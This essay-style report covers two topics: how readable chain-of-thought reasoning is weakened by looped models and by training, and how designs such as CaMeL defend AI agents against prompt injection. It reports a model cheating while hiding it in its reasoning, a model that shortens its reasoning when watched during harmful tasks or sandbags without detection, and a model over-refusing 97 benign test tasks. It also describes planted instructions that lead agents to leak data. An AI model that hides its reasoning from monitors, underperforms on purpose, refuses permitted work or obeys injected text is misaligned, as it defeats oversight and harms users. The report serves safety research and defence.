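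Fan and colleagues could also translate LOTUS's vectors back into the correct written steps, so hidden reasoning can sometimes be read. But they had trained LOTUS to match a written solution at every step. A model trained by trial and error would not have this constraint to keep its vectors translatable. Most of the leading models' recent progress has come from trial-and-error training, and these models are also far larger than LOTUS.

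### Running the same layers again

LOTUS is a "looped transformer", or recurrent-depth model, which sends its vectors through the same layers several times before producing a word. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) explains that looping lets engineers increase the depth of calculation without adding parameters. A company still pays for the computing in each loop, but it can get more out of a smaller model that uses less memory.

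The table shows how much calculation different designs allow between one written token and the next, for an imaginary model with 100 layers.

| Design | Layers of calculation before each written token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 100 |
| All layers run twice | 200 |
| Coconut with 20 continuous thoughts | 2,100 |
| All layers run 64 times | 6,400 |

Running the layers twice is not very different from adding more layers, which companies have done for years. Many more loops would be more worrying, and a company could easily add them. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a recurrent-depth model that could use 64 loops after training, though it had rarely run that many during training. A company might therefore be able to increase the hidden reasoning in a finished model with little or no retraining.

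Small looped models are already available to download, including Nanbeige4.2-3B and ByteDance's Ouro, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*.

### The 2025 warning

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Britain's AI Security Institute and several safety groups published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). It described readable reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" that could be lost in several ways. Developers might reward models for reasoning that looks good, long reinforcement learning might push the reasoning away from ordinary language, or a new architecture might let models reason without words.

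Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well they could monitor each model, publish the results, and weigh any loss of monitorability when deciding how to build a model and whether to release it. They did not ask for a ban on hidden reasoning or set a minimum standard, so a company could follow the advice and still decide that better performance was worth the loss.

### How training can spoil the evidence

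If developers punish a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to stop mentioning it and cheat anyway. Baker and colleagues found that too much of this training had that effect. OpenAI therefore tries to reward only the result and leave the reasoning alone. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that this is why the company hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users. OpenAI would have come under pressure to make the reasoning presentable if customers had seen it. Pachocki acknowledges that the company also had a secondary, commercial reason, to stop competitors from training their own models on the reasoning.

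Companies have broken this rule by accident. OpenAI found that it had graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It saw no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have added. Anthropic has reported a similar accident. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reports that some developers of openly available models grade the reasoning heavily and on purpose.

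Even without such pressure, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where a model used one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

Researchers have since focused on the more modest goal of monitorability, which is whether someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring reasoning on whether a reader can follow it and whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI developed a wider set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

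A model could defeat monitoring if it had enough control over its written reasoning. In March 2026, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* tested for such control by asking models to solve problems while obeying rules about their reasoning, such as discussing genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such rules 2.7 percent of the time in its reasoning and 61.9 percent in its answers. Larger models had more control, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. OpenAI published the result and said it was good that models struggled to control their reasoning.

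### GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of its development. Greenblatt said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of calculation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra used loops. On these figures, Astra is closer to the model in the table that runs its layers twice than to the one that runs them 64 times, and several critics said they were relieved. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki and Greenblatt both signed the 2025 paper.

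OpenAI's own tests showed that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, whatever the cause. When writing between 750 and 1,250 tokens of reasoning, Astra obeyed rules about that reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. According to The Stack, Astra also wrote shorter chains of thought, some almost empty, which left out evidence that a monitor needed. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra shortened it most on tasks where it was doing something harmful.

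OpenAI also instructed Astra to do badly on a test without letting the monitor notice. Astra could do this, and OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried it unprompted, it would "likely be unable to catch it reliably". Monitors given access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning were much better at catching sabotage. In another test, Astra had to solve a mathematics problem secretly while working on something else, and a monitor with access to everything caught it every time. OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra cannot hide reasoning that it needs to write down.

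*Astra is hard to monitor* raises a good objection to this conclusion. A model might write down only the innocent parts of a harmful plan and do the rest in its hidden calculations, just as a revolutionary who knows that the police read his notebook can use it for train times but keep the plot out of it.

### Loops or better models

OpenAI's researchers attributed the decline to Astra's greater intelligence, not to its architecture or to pressure on its reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubted that loops were the cause. He argued that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less of its reasoning. This could reasonably explain shorter reasoning in general, but not why Astra shortened its reasoning more when it was misbehaving and knew that a monitor was present.

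There is evidence that more capable models need less written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the length of tasks models can complete without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated this length at about 30 minutes for Astra in mathematics, far above the trend, but warned that the model may have seen some of the test problems in training.

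In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave a fuller explanation. Models that are better at predicting the next word before any further training are also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over its reasoning, although OpenAI had found in March that reinforcement learning reduced this control. The company expects its models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. These findings make it harder to dismiss architecture as a possible cause of Astra's decline, though they don't show that loops caused it.

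If most of the decline in readability comes from better prediction, avoiding designs that hide reasoning will not be enough to keep it readable. Companies compete to improve prediction because it makes a model better at nearly everything, and none is likely to stop just to keep its models easy to monitor. Readable reasoning would then disappear without any company deciding to give it up.

### What the companies have promised

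Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, and admits that the company can rely on it less and less. OpenAI has said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026) notes that the company did not say what the limit was. OpenAI can therefore set the limit later, which makes the promise hard to break.

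draganover (2026) reports in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how well their models predict text and are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. draganover wants every leading company to publish how those figures relate to what its models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. Constantin writes that companies that follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office. The reports inform the regulator but do not stop a company from releasing a model that is hard to monitor.

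After the Astra report, several researchers called for a common standard. One of them was Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, who had since worked at OpenAI. He wanted the leading companies to commit never to train a large model that reasons mainly in vectors, but they do not appear to have made such an agreement. Pachocki wants governments or independent auditors to enforce minimum safety standards on every developer.

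A shared rule would need something to measure. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes counting how many calculation steps a model can do in a row without passing through readable text, much as the table does. This count separates today's models from designs that could reason in vectors indefinitely. An auditor could calculate it from the design before the company spends money on training. But it would miss models that become harder to monitor because of how a company trains them, and much of what OpenAI found in November was this kind of problem.

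### Whether the loss would matter

Some people at OpenAI think the industry should not rely on readable reasoning at all. Joshua Achiam argued that it was always too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety, and that strategies based on it are "definitely doomed". Another employee, who writes as roon, predicted that within a year researchers would be able to monitor a model's internal signals at least as well as its written reasoning. Anthropic's experiment with hints also supports the sceptics, because a monitor that reads an incomplete account may give false confidence.

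Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it now, while it is useful and nothing can replace it. Greenblatt doubted that reading internal signals would work well within a year, and added that it might overtake chain-of-thought monitoring only because the written reasoning had become worthless. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability. He was not very worried about a model with twice the depth of GPT-4, but thought gradually moving to many loops would be very bad.

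The reply is stronger, at least for now. A monitor can be useful without a complete account of a model's reasoning. The Hugging Face investigators learned much of what they know from reasoning that nobody had guaranteed was faithful. Achiam's warning still matters for a company deciding how much to rely on one method. OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitoring as part of its evidence that Astra was well aligned, although its tests showed that the monitoring had become less reliable.

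### What could decide the outcome

The outcome will probably depend most on how much hidden reasoning improves performance. If 20 loops are much better than two, a company that stays at two will face a growing alignment tax, and its customers can switch to a competitor. If the gain is small, lock-in would protect written reasoning, the safer design, because it has an early lead, as in Arthur's model. Companies have built their training methods and tools around it, and a rival design would have to overcome problems such as Coconut's slow training.

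Developers may also find a way to restore readable reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning helps to predict its output. If a reader who has seen only the question thinks the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, reasoning that makes the answer certain provides one bit of information, and an empty chain of thought provides none. The reward involves no monitor, so it does not directly teach the model to fool one. The method worked on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to deceive a monitor. However, Bakker and Anwar caution that nobody knows whether the improvement would survive further training or a model's attempts to get round it.

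Even if the repair lasts, developers will need to know what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that a safety case based on readable reasoning must also show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe in a single pass. That gets harder to show as models improve. A company might then have to hold back a more capable model that it could not monitor, and would be more willing to do so if its competitors had to meet the same standard.

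## AI agents: security by design or by filtering

Developers monitor a model's chain of thought for signs that the model intends harm. But an AI agent, which acts through tools such as a browser or an email account, can also cause harm because of something it has read. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page or document, and an agent mistakes it for an instruction. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a design that limits what planted text can do, and researchers published a much stronger version in 2025. The best-known agents on sale have wide access to their users' accounts and rely mainly on training, filters and confirmation prompts to protect against prompt injection.

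### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose Ana asks an agent to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. Someone has added an instruction to the page for AI assistants to answer in rhyme, and Ana gets her summary as a poem. This does no harm, but an agent that can also read her email and send messages might obey a planted instruction to forward her email to a stranger.

The agent makes this mistake because a language model receives all its input, including Ana's request and the text of the page, as one sequence of tokens and has to work out which instructions to follow. Willison named the problem after SQL injection, an older attack on websites that pasted visitors' text into database commands. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Nobody has found a reliable equivalent for language models.

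Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in web pages, put markers around outside text, or use another program to filter it. These defences block many attacks but don't guarantee security. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) calls blocking 99 percent of attacks "a failing grade" for security, because attackers look for the remaining 1 percent. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Software makers faced a similar choice with memory safety, where they could remove a whole class of fault or patch individual instances.

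### Two models

The design that Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splits the agent's work between two models. The planner takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. The reader sees outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If Ana asks for a summary of her latest email, it works like this:

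1. The planner tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name VAR1.
2. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1, and the controller gives the email to the reader.
3. The controller stores the reader's summary as VAR2, without showing it to the planner.
4. The planner tells the controller to display VAR2 to Ana.

A planted instruction could spoil the summary, but it could not make the agent delete Ana's email, because the only model that reads the instruction cannot delete anything.

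Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake could let outside text through to the planner. The summary could also contain a lie that persuades Ana to do something harmful herself.

### Checking where the data goes

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, identified another weakness in Willison's pattern. Suppose Ana asks an agent to send Ben the document he requested at their last meeting. The document's title and Ben's address are in the meeting notes, so the reader has to find them. If someone has tampered with the notes, the reader may return a stranger's address, and the agent would then send the document to the wrong person even though the planner's steps have not changed.

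The researchers' system, CaMeL, deals with this by having the planner write its whole plan as a short program. For Ana's request, a simplified version would look like this:

```python
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
title = ask_reader("Which document did Ben request?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Ben's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
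```

The planner writes these lines from Ana's request and a description of the available tools, before anyone opens the notes. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, then runs the program line by line. It labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, and anything calculated from that data inherits the label. So `address` is labelled as coming from the notes.

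Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the company's or user's policy for sending email. The policy might allow the email if the address belongs to a trusted contact. If the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter stops and prompts Ana for approval. She sees only this one prompt, while users who have to approve every action soon start clicking "yes" without reading.

An ordinary sandbox would not offer this protection. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a 2025 paper on using the design in businesses, points out that if the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible-looking email.

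CaMeL cannot help when the user has asked the agent to trust a document. If Ana tells the agent to pay a fake invoice, the account number on it is the data she wanted the agent to use, and the label will not show that the invoice is fake. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that four independently built systems all struggled with cases of this kind, and concludes that they mark a limit of tracking data in general.

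### What CaMeL costs

The usual test for these defences is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, banking, Slack and travel. Some of the material contains planted instructions. The CaMeL paper reported that the system completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. *Twin Agent* (2026) found that attacks on an undefended agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 41.5 percent of the time.

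Later tests by other researchers suggested that CaMeL reduces agents' performance more than earlier results had indicated. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on teams of agents, in which one agent hands parts of a job to others. On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

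Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to fix its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can fetch a second file if the first shows that it's needed, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan already allows for it. In some failures, a database had no records for the requested dates, so an agent returned records for nearby dates, which the rest of the program then used. The planner also needs each tool's output format in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to every tool's description.

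CaMeL also needs more computing. Its designers found that the median task used a little under three times as many tokens with CaMeL as without it. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports much larger increases on AgentDojo under attack. With a Gemini model, CaMeL raised the average time per task from 11 to 165 seconds, and the model read about eleven times as many tokens. With a Llama model, the time rose from 14 to 105 seconds. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL used the most tokens of the defences it compared. Both papers present competing defences, so the researchers had no particular reason to tune CaMeL well, but even the designers' figure would matter to a company serving millions of users.

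Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous". A company can write the policies for its employees, but strict policies block legitimate work and loose ones let attacks through. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with its policies switched on, every attack failed but the agent became far less useful. With the policies off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against one model.

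In another of those tests, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file said, so the file again controlled what the agent did. Separating the planner from the reader cannot prevent this unless a policy also limits what the program may do.

### Teams of agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that a team of agents can be insecure even if every member uses CaMeL. For example, the lead agent might ask one agent to look up some records and another to send a summary of them to a colleague. The first agent correctly treats what it finds as untrusted. But if the lead agent pastes the summary into its request to the second agent, that agent's planner reads it as part of its trusted instructions.

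The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, much as a database can receive a command separately from a user's text. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents. Each figure is based on 949 attempts, and CaMeL ran without any policies.

| Model | Undefended | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
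| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Flash Lite's low undefended rate probably reflects weakness, since it completed only 28 percent of the ordinary tasks and may have been just as bad at carrying out an attacker's instructions. In the newest models, training had already stopped nearly all of these attacks, so a company has less to gain from CaMeL. But the attacks in AgentDojo are fixed and well known. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, because in a large separate test, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

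Defences based on training can also make a model less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when they contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the test's setting with attacks. It may refuse far less in normal use.

### Agents with wide access

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity all released agents that could operate a web browser for the user. When Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome that August, it said it considered such agents inevitable because so much work happens in browsers. OpenAI wrote in December that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and described a continuing effort to find attacks and train its models against them.

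An agent in the user's own browser is useful largely because the user is already logged in to her email, bank and work accounts. The agent's access to these accounts undermines the same-origin policy, a rule browsers have followed since 1995 that generally stops one website from reading another's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, text planted on one page could lead the agent to expose data from other sites.

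Other researchers kept finding weaknesses. In June 2026 the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their safeguards, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026).

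Companies often ask the user to confirm risky actions, such as a purchase. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Anthropic later reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them, but someone who says yes that often can easily miss a harmful one.

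### The Model Context Protocol

To connect agents to tools, developers at first had to build a separate connection for almost every pairing of an AI application and an outside service. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections. A service that supports MCP sends the agent a list of its tools and instructions for calling them. The standard had a strong network effect, since it became more useful to AI applications as more services supported it, and vice versa. OpenAI and Google announced support within six months.

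The first version did not specify authorisation, which is how a service checks who is connecting and what they may do. A revision in March 2025 added rules based on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. Another revision that June left authorisation optional but required applications using it to state which service each access token was for, so that a malicious service could not reuse the token elsewhere.

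This order of events fits Anderson's account of platforms that attract programmers first and add security later. A more innocent explanation is that many early MCP connections ran between programs on the user's own computer, where there was less need for a remote login system.

Authorisation does not stop prompt injection. It can establish that Ana's agent may read her email, but not whether a sentence in one of those emails is an instruction from Ana. Under the specification, a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, so MCP leaves this problem to the application and its confirmation prompts. A developer could put CaMeL's interpreter between the agent and its MCP tools, but the protocol does not require it.

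### How much training and filters have improved

Anthropic's figures show rapid progress. In August 2025, 23.6 percent of its test attacks on Claude for Chrome succeeded without special safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. That November, it reported that about 1 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, even though the attacker adapted its attempts. The tests were not identical, and Anthropic said even 1 percent was a meaningful risk.

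Low reported attack success rates can be misleading. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences. Most of these defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. A guarantee like CaMeL's does not depend on guessing what attackers will try, although it covers only what the plan and policies control.

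As models improve, they write better plans, so fewer tasks fail because of CaMeL. But they also resist more attacks without it, which makes CaMeL look less necessary. A company that judges by average results may therefore never find switching worthwhile, even as switching causes fewer failures.

### Restricted modes and partial separation

Some companies have since offered ways to limit an agent's access. ChatGPT Atlas launched in October 2025 with an option to run the agent logged out of the user's accounts. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which switches off some tools and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that a planted instruction cannot make ChatGPT send data out through a live web request. OpenAI aimed it at a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security staff, and left it off by default.

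Meta suggested a rule of thumb called the "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison described in the same article. An agent should do at most two of three things without human supervision: read untrusted material, use private data, and change something or communicate with the outside world. The agent that sends Ben his document does all three, as does almost any agent that works in a logged-in browser. A company would therefore have to remove a lot from these agents to follow the rule strictly.

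Google has come closest to putting the two-model idea into a mass-market product. In December 2025 it described a security system for Chrome's agent that includes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which it said was partly inspired by Willison's pattern and CaMeL. The critic receives only a description of each proposed action, not the text of the web pages, and can reject actions that do not serve the user's request. Chrome also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task. But the model that plans the actions still reads the pages, which CaMeL's planner never does. This lets the agent react to what it finds, but it means Google cannot guarantee that outside text won't shape the plan.

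Programming agents have moved in a similar direction. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025 that limits which files the agent can change and which websites it can contact. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84 percent. Like Rust, it gave users a reason besides security to want it, because it reduced interruptions.

### Whether general agents could have used CaMeL

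If Ana tells her agent to deal with this morning's emails, the right actions depend on what the emails say, so the planner cannot write a useful program before they are read. CaMeL suits requests whose steps are clear in advance, but customers were buying agents that could handle requests like Ana's. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) accepts this trade-off. According to an extract published by Conffab, it says general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models and recommends building more limited ones.

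Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder still to secure this way, because the planner has to predict what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design for these agents with a token overhead of 1.88 times, or 6.57 times with extra checks. Misleading content on the screen could still fool the agent about what it was clicking.

These are strong engineering reasons for not building every agent on CaMeL, which was only a research prototype when the first browser agents went on sale. They justify the defaults less well, because a company could use a fixed plan for simple requests, or start the agent logged out and let users add accounts one at a time. Either would make the product less impressive when people first try it, and a competitor could offer more. A hijacked agent could also harm people like Ben, whose messages are in Ana's inbox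 and who had no say in her choice of agent.

### Pressure from buyers

Businesses have more power than individual users to demand a safer design. Microsoft sells AI products and buys models from other companies to put in them. On October 10, 2026, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat a model like an employee with access to important systems, who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. He said they should assume from the start that the model is compromised, keep the controls on its access outside the model, and record its actions in a form it cannot alter. He wanted to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

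Nadella encouraged companies to have models test and check each other, but warned that a company relying on this alone could end up with "nested black boxes". The same warning applies to an agent protected only by AI filters. His principles are close to those of CaMeL, in which ordinary software decides what the agent may do, but they do not require a planner that never reads outside text. A company could therefore follow them with a conventional agent and strict permissions. Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so it would profit if other companies took his advice. He repeated the argument at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney in November, where he said that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail (Neely, 2026, *Treat your AI models as insider risk*).

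A month before Nadella's essay, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) linked it to growing concern in the industry. The 37-page draft is meant to guide models developed from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

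The code describes how a model should behave, so Microsoft will have to rely on training to get models to follow it. Even a model that puts its user first can mistake a stranger's text for the user's wishes. Nadella's external controls would limit the damage from that mistake, and a business can require them by contract without waiting for models that never make it.
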